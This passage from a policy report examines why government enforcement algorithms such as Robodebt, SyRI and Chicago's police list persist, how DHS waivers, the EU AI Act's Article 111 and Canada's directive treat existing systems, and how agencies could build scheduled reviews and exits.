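In September 2026, DHS revised its AI policy. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that the new directive keeps a ban on using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals or improper predictions of their future behaviour. But it lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including that ban.

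Tom Bowman of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". He noted that the privacy and civil rights offices do not independently review waivers, that DHS need not tell Congress or the public about them, and that they have no expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center acknowledged that waivers must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but expected any competent official to find a justification that meets those requirements.

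That limit gives the seven practices some protection. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so a DHS waiver of one of them should still need a written risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly certification. DHS had promised as much in its 2025 compliance plan, which Langevin summarises. The ban on large-scale monitoring lacks this protection because it is the department's own rule and M-25-21 has no equivalent. The chief AI officer can therefore allow a monitoring programme indefinitely unless another law forbids it.

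The question matters in practice because ICE awarded a $125 million contract that same month for services that could monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson said that any AI in the contract is subject to applicable governance and reporting rules, and that ICE will assess whether its use is consistent with the directive. This does not answer the critics, because a use with a waiver would be consistent with the directive. There is a case for some emergency power, for example to trace missing people after a disaster, but a waiver for that purpose could expire after a few weeks.

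### How many systems ended

The changes that FedScoop identified between January and July 2026 add up as follows.

| Change | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Retired | Five: four at DHS and one at State |
| Retired or moved back to pre-deployment | Four at Veterans Affairs |
| Reclassified from high-impact to not high-impact | At least five: two at Energy, one at the Environmental Protection Agency and two or more at DHS |
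| Moved back to pilot | One at DHS |
| Removed from the inventory without explanation | One at DHS |

At most nine identified uses ended, and relabelling was about as common as retirement. Counting the 46 uses that DHS had already excluded by January would make relabelling far more common, though some of those were probably never high-impact in any ordinary sense. More uses ended if Labor and NASA did remove the non-compliant ones they mentioned. For comparison, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* counted more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies in 2025, up 69 per cent in a year.

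These numbers can't show how many uses ended because of the order. An agency might retire a tool because it failed a test, the contract ran out or staff disliked it, and an inventory entry doesn't have to give the reason. The inventories also count uses rather than systems, so DHS lists Mobile Fortify once for ICE and again for CBP. Brookings notes that some agencies give their uses no permanent identifier, so a tool that disappears from one year's list could return under another name in the next.

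Many AI uses do not appear in the public inventories. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported in August that the FBI had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, although recent growth may explain part of the gap. DHS's inspector general found 66 uses on an internal list that the department had left out of its public reporting without formal justification, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The inspector general also found that DHS had no formal process to check the information it published, as Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported.

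EconoTimes also reports that GAO reviewed DHS's January inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, an improvement on the 2023 inventory, which GAO had criticised for gaps. But the January inventory listed Mobile Fortify's impact assessment as unfinished, so an entry could evidently contain the required information even when the tool lacked the required safeguard. In the June version, ICE states that it has set up sufficient monitoring of the app, but gives no error rate or other results. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards of openness.

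Inventories also leave out most details of how agencies shut systems down. People whom ICE rated with the Hurricane Score cannot learn from its inventory entry whether their scores are still in their files or whether officers may still use them.

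## How EU and Canadian rules treat systems already in use

The US order gave agencies a year to bring existing tools into compliance, while the European Union and Canada wrote exemptions for older systems into their rules. Under the EU's AI Act, most high-risk systems in use before the new duties begin are exempt, although public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Canada's directive on automated decisions exempts systems from before April 2020 and sets no end date for the exemption.

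### Article 111 and its dates

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for a larger group of high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for a benefit, or to reduce or reclaim one. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep technical records and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the act's requirements. Organisations that use the system have lighter duties, such as human oversight.

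These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them and the national regulators were behind schedule. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

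Article 111 of the act deals with systems already in use. After the amendments, its dates and those of the bans are as follows.

| Type of system | Counts as old if in use before | When it must comply |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Only after a significant change in design |
| Either kind, if intended for public authorities | The same dates | By 2 August 2030, or sooner after a significant change |
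| AI components of the EU's large border and police databases | 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |
| Banned uses | No exemption | Since 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for two new bans |

When lawmakers postponed the duties, they also postponed the cut-off for existing systems. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows both the old and new wording. A private company's Annex III system is now exempt from the duties if it goes into service by 1 December 2027, 16 months later than under the original act. Lawmakers kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities, so the authorities' extra time shrank from four years to two years and eight months.

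The first database listed in SpringLex's *Annex X Union legislative acts on large-scale it systems* (2024) is the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to share alerts about people who are wanted, missing or barred from entry. Each listed database is evaluated under its own law, and evaluators must take the AI Act's requirements into account.

Enforcement systems made only of fixed rules will usually fall outside the EU's AI Act, because the 2024 text from the Council of the European Union defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Robodebt only divided one number by another, so it would have been outside the act and would not have needed an exemption.

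### A fraud-scoring model bought in 2025

Suppose Ana's agency began using its vendor's scoring model in March 2025. The model probably counts as high-risk because the agency uses it to reclaim benefits. A vendor can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasons and register the system. It cannot make this argument for a system that profiles people, as a fraud score normally does. *EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen et al., 2026) reports that officials were still working out the boundaries in June 2026, when the European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems.

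If nobody changes the model, the agency and its vendor have until August 2030 to comply, rather than December 2027. By then, the model will have scored people for more than five years. A private employer with an equally old and unchanged tool for screening job applicants would never have to comply.

Suppose the vendor retrains the model on newer cases in March 2029. According to the Council of the European Union, a "significant change" means much the same as a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is either a change of purpose or a change that the developer did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance.

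That definition is hard to apply to old systems. A model from 2025 never had a conformity assessment, so it has no list of planned changes, and nobody has established whether it complied. The act's recital 128, reproduced by DATUREX (2024), makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, but only if the developer determined those changes in advance and assessed them, so the vendor cannot rely on it either. If the retrained model uses new kinds of data or flags noticeably different people, the vendor will struggle to argue that compliance is unaffected. All the duties, including the conformity assessment, would then apply from March 2029, 17 months earlier than for the unchanged model.

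The same retraining in October 2027 would not bring the deadline forward, because only changes from 2 December 2027 onwards count. The European Union clarified in 2026 that if one unit of a system was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, other units of the same type and model get the same exemption as long as the design does not change. A second agency could therefore buy the 2025 model in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

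### Bans that apply to systems of any age

Article 5 lists the banned uses, and an organisation must stop them however old its system is. Three of these bans matter most to enforcement agencies:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if this leads to unjustified treatment or to treatment in an unrelated context
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
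- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people.

The others cover harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, scraping faces from the internet to build databases, reading emotions at work or school, and inferring traits such as race or political views from biometric data. Since 2 December 2026, the act has also banned AI that produces realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

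A European police force with a list like Chicago's might have had to stop using it in February 2025. The force could have argued that the ban allowed its scores because they supported officers' own assessments based on objective facts about crimes. Forecasts of where burglaries will happen are generally outside the ban because they don't assess individuals.

Lawmakers gave operators only about four months to prepare for the two new bans, so they can evidently apply rules to existing systems quickly when they consider a use unacceptable.

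### Whether old systems deserve an exemption

The Council of the European Union justified the exemption by citing the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. These are good reasons for a delay. An agency that has used a model since 2021 may no longer have the records of how its vendor trained it, and the vendor may have gone out of business. If the duties applied immediately, the agency would have to break the law or switch off a tool that its staff could not replace in time. Until the technical standards exist, even a willing vendor would struggle to know what counts as an adequate test.

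The exemption arguably rewards agencies for leaving old systems untouched. If an agency discovers in 2028 that its model wrongly flags too many foreign nationals, as Amsterdam's did, fixing it may require a significant change, which would make all the duties apply immediately. If the agency left the model alone, it could wait until 2030 to comply. A vendor might also split a redesign into small updates and claim that none was significant.

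For public authorities, this incentive lasts at most 32 months, and other laws limit it. Data protection and human rights law apply to systems of any age, and Dutch judges relied on these laws alone to stop SyRI. The 2026 amendments also allow organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, but do not require them to look for it. The permanent exemption for private operators is much harder to defend, because the need for continuity is temporary.

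### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, and departments had to comply from April 2020. It covers about 97 federal institutions but not the Canada Revenue Agency, a large omission for enforcement because the agency collects taxes and pays family benefits. Unlike the AI Act, the directive can apply to systems that follow fixed rules.

A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before launching a system. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the system's impact level. The requirements in the table come from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

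| Level | Risk score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Software may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Software may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

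At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts.

Good safeguards can lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. Suppose a fraud model gets 90 risk points, which is 53 per cent and therefore Level III, where a person must make each final decision. If the department earns 60 of the 75 points for safeguards, exactly 80 per cent, the risk score falls to 76.5 points, or 45 per cent. That puts the model at Level II, where software may decide alone. With 59 points for safeguards, the model would stay at Level III.

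Officials who don't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious when the question is about safeguards, but when it is about risks, a department can get a lower impact level by knowing less about its vendor's model.

### Publication, scheduled review and older systems

Departments must publish the final assessment before launch, in English and French, on the government's open data portal. They must then review, approve and update it on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Each department chooses how often to schedule reviews. The Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV, and for those that handle many cases or operate in fast-changing conditions, but sets no maximum interval. This makes the review clause weak, because a department could schedule reviews ten years apart and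 still meet the requirement.

Canada's directive on automated decision-making is itself due for review every two years. During the fourth review, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the software, and use these records to correct problems. The records would be good evidence for an exit criterion, but the proposal set no number of complaints or overrides at which a system must stop. The resulting update, in June 2025, strengthened testing, monitoring and senior officials' accountability.

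Two provisions of the 2023 version would make it easier to retire a system. Departments had to obtain and keep every released version of a vendor's software, whereas Chicago's police had no copy of their own model. At Levels III and IV, departments also needed continuity plans in case the system became unavailable, which is close to requiring a fallback process. The 2024 proposal kept the rule about copies but dropped the one about continuity plans.

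The Government of Canada's June 2025 guide keeps older systems exempt until a department significantly modifies them. A fraud model bought in 2025 therefore needs a published assessment before its first use, while an identical one bought in March 2020 does not. The incentive to leave the older model unchanged is probably weaker than in the EU, because a questionnaire and a review cost less than a full conformity assessment, but Canada's incentive has no end date.

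Canada has previously imposed new duties on systems already in use. In April 2023, the government gave departments a year to bring existing systems into line with requirements on explanations, bias testing, data governance, expert review and effects on different groups, according to the copy of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)* (2023) in AGORA, a database of AI laws. If departments could manage that in a year, the government could reasonably set a deadline for systems from before 2020 too.

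### Evidence of compliance and the penalties

Public evidence of how well departments comply is limited. The government published its first register of federal AI systems in November 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled it from published impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and lists of the personal data that departments hold. Their use of these other sources suggests that the assessments alone give an incomplete account of the government's AI.

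This does not prove that departments broke the rules, because the register includes AI used for any purpose, while the directive covers only systems that make or support decisions affecting people's rights or interests. The directive also covers rule-based software that an AI register may leave out. Calculating a meaningful compliance rate would require a list of the systems the directive covers.

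Under the 2023 version, a department that fails to comply could face any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. That version does not require the department to stop using the system. The 2024 proposal removed the section on consequences, though the Treasury Board presumably keeps its general powers over departments. A department can ask a government-wide review board for an exception, with a written rationale and the approval of two of its senior officials.

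### If nobody acts by the deadline

The rules differ in what happens to a system if its operator simply keeps using it.

| Rule and system | Deadline | Result if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, private operator's old high-risk system | None | It stays in use lawfully while its design is unchanged |
| AI Act, public authority's old high-risk system | 2 August 2030 | The authority breaks the law, but the system keeps running until somebody stops it |
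| Canada's directive, system from before April 2020 | None | It stays outside the directive |
| Canada's directive, newer system | The department's own review date | The assessment goes out of date and the system keeps running |
| US order, high-impact AI | 3 April 2026 | The agency is supposed to stop using it |

None of these rules is a sunset clause, though the US order comes closest. The AI Act has stronger enforcement than the US order. National regulators can order corrections and, if those aren't made, a recall, which can mean disabling the system. Each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities.

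A regulator can use these powers only if it knows that a system exists. Public authorities will have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database, but they have until August 2030 to meet this and the other duties for old systems that have not changed.

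## Why enforcement systems stay in use: the cases compared

Government lawyers questioned Robodebt's method in 2014, and a Dutch deputy ombudsman questioned the tax authority's nationality indicator in 2013. Both systems ran until November 2019. Their managers could have stopped them at any time, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, so a lack of power does not explain the delay. Researchers have collected many more cases of systems being ended, which help show why this happens but not how often.

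### What the surveys of abandoned systems can show

Redden and colleagues found their 61 paused or cancelled systems by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. In 18 cases a government pre-emptively banned or suspended a technology, often facial recognition. Another 12 projects ended during development or after a pilot. Agencies had already begun using the remaining 31 systems, and 18 of those stopped as a result of a government review or legal challenge. An agency's own doubts about effectiveness played a part in half of the 61 cases. Officials do act on such doubts, but stopping a system already in use usually takes outside pressure as well.

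Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in business and government, 24 of which ended in abandonment. By comparing quick endings with slow ones, they identified seven factors that matter:

- whether the people affected use the product themselves or are only its subjects
- what the owner hopes to gain from it
- how many other processes depend on it
- whether the public knows that it exists
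- whether outsiders can test it
- how visible the criticism is
- whether regulators and lawmakers are willing to act.

Most enforcement systems do badly on this list because they are used on people who may not know about them, and agencies often keep the details secret. Systems took the longest to end when courts or regulators forced the decision. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

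A newer study suggests that public records give a skewed picture of why systems end. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 abandoned systems, 77 of which had already been in use. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of these endings, and shortages of money, time or expertise to only four. They also collected 17 cases from people who build AI, covering projects that their organisations had abandoned or that the builders thought should have been. Only three of these involved ethical concerns, while nine involved shortages. The sample is tiny and most of its projects never reached the public, but it makes sense that journalists hear about discrimination more often than about maintenance budgets.

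None of these studies yields a retirement rate. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 cases for variety and stopped adding more when they found no new themes, so the figure of 24 out of 40 reflects their selection. The 91 endings are about 4 per cent of the incident database, but a system enters that database only after somebody complains about it. Calculating a true rate would require a list of all the systems in use, with their start and end dates. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18 per cent of countries require governments to disclose their algorithmic systems. Even with a list, researchers would have to decide what counts as an ending. Chappidi and Singh excluded some apparent abandonments because the owner had only changed the system or later brought it back.

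### Savings in the budget and skills that have gone

When a finance ministry counts expected recoveries as revenue, whoever stops the system has to find the money elsewhere. Robodebt's expected savings were already in the Australian budget when the press exposed errors in the debts, and the department kept calculating them by averaging people's income.

Research on whole agencies shows a similar pattern. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that US federal agencies were less likely to end when deficits were high. One possible reason is that closing an agency can cost money immediately and save it only later. An enforcement system is even harder to give up because, on paper, it brings in money. Chicago's list brought in none and depended on a federal grant, and it ended soon after the grant did.

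Loss of skills is a less visible obstacle. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* describes an IT company that discovered how much skill its accountants had lost only after it stopped using software to manage its fixed assets, such as equipment. According to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*, the accountants could not complete the task without the software, which caused major problems for clients. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023) explains that people who rely on software check its results less carefully and practise less, and that neither they nor their managers may realise their skills are fading.

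This evidence comes from private-sector accounting, but some US officials had much the same problem, because they had no trained assessors when judges struck down their care algorithms. The Dutch benefits department stopped using its model easily, which suggests that some agencies may also overestimate how much they depend on their systems.

### Connections, contracts and legal duties

Johnson and colleagues describe a "domino effect" when other processes depend on an algorithm. An organisation can switch off a stand-alone chatbot in an afternoon, but an agency that removes a step from its payment system may have to change every step that follows. Services Australia's computers could not handle a full freeze on Robodebt recoveries, and the jobseeker software kept cancelling some payments after the decision to stop. These problems explain messy endings better than late ones, since neither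 agency spent years trying and failing to switch off its system.

Vendor contracts seem to matter less than expected in these cases. The agencies responsible for Robodebt, the Dutch model and the Gangs Matrix ran those systems themselves. Where a vendor is involved, the contract can also give an agency a convenient time to stop using the system. Redden and colleagues list procurement or ownership among the reasons for six of the 61 cancellations they studied.

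A vendor may have little financial reason to withdraw a faulty product. After a court ruled against the way Arkansas had introduced an algorithm for allocating home care, the state had to pay $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut. The vendor, interRAI, paid none of it. Hundreds of others in a similar position got no compensation, and other customers could keep using the product.

A legal duty can also make a system look compulsory. When Australia's jobseeker penalties were mandatory, for example, an agency that switched off the software would have needed another way to impose them. More often, the law specifies the result and leaves the method open. Human Services had to recover genuine overpayments, but no law required it to average anyone's income. Managers who confuse the duty with the software can sincerely believe they have to keep the software.

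### The price of admitting a mistake

If an agency stops a system because it is unlawful, everyone the system has affected has a reason to ask for their money back, and the potential refunds grow for as long as it runs. Suppose an agency collects 1,000 wrong debts a month, averaging €500. If it stops after a year, it owes €6 million in refunds. After five years it owes €30 million, and its managers must also explain why they waited. Managers can therefore find it harder to stop in the fifth year than in the first, even though the case for stopping is much stronger.

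Australian officials acted as though they understood this when they avoided binding rulings on averaging, both at the tribunal and in *Masterton*. Avoiding those rulings limited the damage from each case while new wrong debts accumulated.

The risk of blame also gives managers a reason to keep a system running. If a manager turns off a fraud check and a gang steals millions the next month, reporters can name the manager and the date. If the check stays on, the harm is spread across thousands of separate cases, and the policy team, the lawyers and the programmers can each blame someone else. The Dutch tax authority built its model in 2013, while a gang's benefit fraud was in the news. Accountability for harm came more slowly in Australia, where investigators did not find two officials guilty of corrupt conduct until more than six years after Robodebt was halted.

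Fear of blame is difficult to prove because officials seldom record it. The closest evidence is the Ombudsman's criticism that the employment department appeared to have passed its legal risk to jobseekers. Frimpong argues that blame avoidance can continue after a system is withdrawn, when people hold on to the software's justifications for what they did. DeLeon (1977) argued in *A theory of termination in the policy process* that agencies need internal incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones. Officials who expect only blame have an incentive to avoid doing either.

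### Scattered victims and flattering error rates

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on other people. A customer can see a bad result and complain publicly. Someone with a €250 benefit debt may think it is their own mistake, and even if they don't, a lawyer would cost more than the debt. British students were in a much better position in 2020 because they received their algorithmic grades at the same time and could compare them with friends' grades. They protested together, and exam boards withdrew the results.

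Some agencies also make the individual prove that the software is wrong. Redden and colleagues describe this in Robodebt and MiDAS, which Michigan used from 2013 to 2015 to find fraud in unemployment claims. When a person doesn't respond because they lack old payslips, the agency treats their silence as agreement and doesn't count the case as an error.

An error rate based on successful appeals can be far too low. For example, an agency might raise 10,000 debts in a year, of which 4,000 are wrong. If 5 per cent of the wrongly charged people appeal and win, 200 debts are reversed. An agency that counts only those reversals as errors reports an error rate of 2 per cent when the true rate is 40 per cent.

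The reported rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of wrongly charged people who win an appeal, so systems with very different true rates can have the same reported rate.

| Wrong debts out of 10,000 | Share of wrongly charged people who appeal and win | Reversals | Reported error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 200 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 2% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 2% |

A manager who sees only the last two columns can't tell an excellent system from a terrible one. The trend can also mislead. If the agency removes the telephone number from its letters and only 2.5 per cent of wrongly charged people now win an appeal, reversals fall to 100 and the reported error rate drops to 1 per cent, which looks like progress.

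The same mistake affects the budget. At an average of €1,000 per debt, the accounts show €10 million in debts and €200,000 in reversals, but €3.8 million of the remaining €9.8 million is not owed. Officials who use these figures to defend the system may be doing so honestly.

Police lists have no equivalent of an appeal rate, since most people never learn they are listed. Police records can also appear to confirm a forecast, because officers find more crime where the software sends them.

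### Nine endings side by side

| System | What led to the stop | Time from first serious warning | Fallback | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Court cases and the Solicitor-General's advice | 5 years | Checks against payslips and bank statements | Refunds and cancelled debts, under pressure from a class action |
| Jobseeker cancellations for persistent failures | Outside lawyers' advice, which led to a pause | 10 months | No cancellations, while suspensions continued | Repayment through a compensation scheme |
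| Dutch tax authority's model | Managers needed the staff elsewhere | About 6 years | Benefit payments continued without the model's checks | Compensation for the wider affair |
| SyRI | Court ruling | About 6 years, counted from its legal basis | Each agency's own checks | Few to reopen |
| Smart Check | The trial missed its goals | 3 months after the trial | Caseworkers resumed screening | Few to reopen |
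| Gangs Matrix | A lawsuit and an oversight review | More than 5 years | Another scoring tool | Police told partners whom they had removed, and planned to delete the data |
| Chicago's list | The federal grant ended | About 3 years | Police chose people in other ways | The inspector general told police to remove the scores |
| LASER | Campaigners and an inspector general's review | At least 8 months | A new patrol strategy | Not known |
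| PredPol in Los Angeles | Cost, according to the police chief | At least 1 year | The same new strategy | Not known |

These delays depend on which warning counts as the first. The Dutch deputy ombudsman's 2013 warning was mild. Counting instead from the 2017 tip-off to the data protection authority gives a delay of about two and a half years. For Robodebt, counting from the press reports of December 2016 gives about three years.

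Legal pressure played a large part in four of the nine endings, and money or staffing in three. Only Amsterdam stopped because a test showed that its system had missed goals the city set beforehand. Other places often had better evidence, but nobody had committed to acting on it. Chicago's police, for example, were free to dismiss RAND's evaluation.

Large numbers of past decisions explain the longest delays better than the lack of a fallback does. Robodebt, the Dutch model and the Matrix had all affected many people by the time the warnings became hard to ignore, while Smart Check had run for three months. Human Services did have a fallback, since it had checked discrepancies by hand until 2015 and its staff could still ask for payslips. But SyRI also lasted about six years with few completed cases, probably because its secrecy left critics with little to test. These causes cannot be separated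 using nine well-known cases, especially as the cases became known partly because something had gone badly wrong.

### How well termination theory fits

Political scientists have studied the ending of agencies and programmes since the 1970s. Herbert Kaufman found in 1976 that only about 15 per cent of the US federal agencies he studied from 1923 had disappeared by 1973. According to Birchall's *Termination Theory and National Climate Change Mitigation Programs*, Eugene Bardach also wrote in 1976 that termination was "exceedingly difficult" and that governments rarely attempted it.

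Later researchers thought this too pessimistic. Kaufman had compared two dates and so missed every agency that governments created and abolished in between. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) counted 426 US agencies created from 1946 and found that about three in five had ended by the close of 1997, although their functions usually moved elsewhere. In *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) conclude that public bodies are far from immortal, but that the measured rate depends on whether researchers count mergers and changes of name. The same problem applies to software such as PredPol, which either ended when its vendor renamed it or survived as part of another company's product, depending on what counts as an ending.

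Birchall explains the six obstacles in Peter deLeon's theory. They fit enforcement systems unevenly.

| Obstacle | Meaning | Closest match in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual reluctance | People dislike discovering that a policy rests on a mistake | Officials left the 2018 legal draft on averaging unfinished |
| Institutional permanence | Founders design a body to outlast political change | Weak, since most of the systems had little legal protection of their own |
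| Dynamic conservatism | A body changes its purpose in order to survive | PredPol's vendor began to sell its forecasts as patrol management |
| Anti-termination coalitions | People with a stake in the programme organise to defend it | Ministers and police chiefs defended their systems |
| Legal obstacles | Legal process delays the ending | Mostly the reverse, since courts and lawyers forced several endings |
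| High start-up costs | Stopping wastes past spending, and an alternative costs more | US states had to train new care assessors |

The coalitions that defend enforcement systems differ from those in the older studies. When the US government tried to close its national leprosy hospital, patients, staff and the local community resisted for nearly 50 years because they wanted the service to continue. Few people want to stay on a police list or keep a false debt, so enforcement systems have to rely on defenders inside government. That should make the systems easier to end, but the people they target also have little political influence. Japan's policy of isolating leprosy patients is a closer parallel. It continued long after scientists knew that most patients did not need isolation, because conservative experts defended it, patients were ambivalent and politicians gave the issue low priority.

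The theory's main prediction, that politics decides whether a programme ends, fits these cases less well. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, lists cost, inefficiency and ideology as reasons for ending a programme, and considers ideology the most important. Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk when their political opponents gained power. According to Birchall, New Zealand's government dropped two climate programmes for political reasons after the 2008 election, and COVIDSafe ended three months after a change of government. But the government that launched Robodebt also halted it, and a court ended SyRI.

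One reason for the difference may be that catching cheats appeals to politicians of many parties. *How do populist discourses influence policy termination?* (Bhatia, 2025) shows how leaders in Ontario built support for ending a carbon-trading scheme and a sex-education curriculum. A similar campaign would be hard to build against a scoring model that most voters have never heard of. Courts also have more power over software than over agencies. A judge can't normally abolish a welfare department for performing badly, but can rule that its method of calculating debts is unlawful.

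Bardach distinguished policies that end with a "bang", through one decision after a long political struggle, from those that end with a "whimper" as their resources dwindle. Robodebt's halt was close to a bang, although it did not follow a change of government, as such endings usually do. Chicago's list ended with a whimper when its funding ran out.

A typology by Adam and colleagues, which Birchall summarises, is more useful here. It combines an organisation's resistance to being ended with politicians' incentive to end it.

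- **High resistance, high incentive:** the likely result is reform. London's police spent four years repairing the Matrix after the criticism of 2018.
- **Low resistance, high incentive:** the likely result is termination, as with Smart Check.
- **High resistance, low incentive:** nothing changes. Robodebt was in this position until the court cases.
- **Low resistance, low incentive:** the programme survives, but precariously, as Chicago's list did until its grant ran out.

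The typology fits the cases well, but a little too easily, because nobody measured resistance or incentive beforehand and it is tempting to infer both from the outcomes. It is more useful as a reminder that a weak system can last for years if nobody has a reason to attack it.

### Systems that last because they work

All these obstacles apply to systems that should have ended, but many systems may stay in use simply because they work. Few patients would want Veterans Affairs to switch off the software that helps its doctors read breast exams. Respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey described 23 projects that they considered justified and five that their organisations had continued against their judgement. Builders may judge their own work generously, but they are unlikely to have reported so many good projects if most were as bad as Robodebt.

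Long survival is weak evidence of quality. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that those that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. Ministers tended to close agencies their predecessors had created, particularly those that attracted media attention, and the replacements performed no better. Age may also protect a programme regardless of its merits. The Niskanen Center, a US think tank, describes research in which about 1 per cent of federal programmes ended outright each year, and those that lasted a decade became much more likely to continue unchanged. Agencies and spending programmes differ from software, but there is no obvious reason to expect software to face a stricter test.

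If a system survives because it works, its operator should be able to show results. PredPol's defenders could at least cite a randomised trial. The department that ran Robodebt had no estimate of the system's error rate, and nobody evaluated Chicago's later models. Proven success therefore cannot explain why those two systems lasted, though their managers may well have believed they worked.

Repair is a more plausible reason to keep a system, and it can succeed. In the Australian case, a programmer can correct the date from which the software counts four weeks, and anyone can check the result against a calendar. Repair was less successful with the Matrix. The list became much smaller, but about 80 per cent of the people on it were still Black. In Amsterdam, repair shifted the bias from one group to another. The Australian error is easier to fix because the law determines the correct date,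 whereas the police and the city had to decide whom it was fair to select.

More accurate software does not settle that kind of question. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) quotes an ethical review by Dare and Gambrill, who saw "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". They have a good point, because a worse prediction can leave a child in danger or send investigators to a safe home. But they did not ask in the review whether signs of poverty should count towards a family's risk score. A county that thinks they should can keep improving the tool, but one that objects to scoring families on poverty still has a reason to stop using it, even if the scores become more accurate.

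## How to build a scheduled review and an exit

Of the nine endings compared above, only Amsterdam's followed from a test the operator had committed to in advance. An agency can make the same commitment for a system it expects to use for years. Most of the work comes before launch, when the agency can still turn down the vendor and its own officers still know how to do the job without software.

Governments have tried many of the steps somewhere, but none of the cases combined them.

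| Stage | Step | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Measure how well staff do the work | A US federal requirement for high-impact AI |
| Before launch | Set an exit criterion | Amsterdam set goals for its pilot, without a numerical limit |
| Before launch | Secure data and testing rights in the contract | A US federal requirement since late 2025, with no known test in a shutdown |
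| In use | Keep staff practised in the fallback process | Proposed |
| In use | Audit random flags | Amsterdam had experts re-examine flagged cases in a trial, but routine blind audits are a proposal |
| In use | Halt the system if the law changes | Proposed |
| At the date | End the system unless someone renews it | Common for agencies and surveillance powers, but none of the enforcement systems had such a date |
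| Wind-down | Stop decisions and correct past ones | Australia did both, late and under pressure |
| Wind-down | Recall shared data | London's police did part of this |
| Wind-down | Have an outsider confirm that the system has stopped | Proposed |

Official guidance covers parts of this procedure. *AI RMF Core* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends outcomes for managing AI risk. It is voluntary and under revision. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to most US federal agencies when they buy AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has the most detailed instructions for shutting a system down. It uses "must" for many of them, but on its release the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only encouraged agencies to begin applying it.

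The Australian standard applies to software that infers how to produce its outputs, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction*, so it would not have covered Robodebt's arithmetic. An agency should use the same procedure for systems that apply fixed rules, which produced the most wrong debts in these cases.

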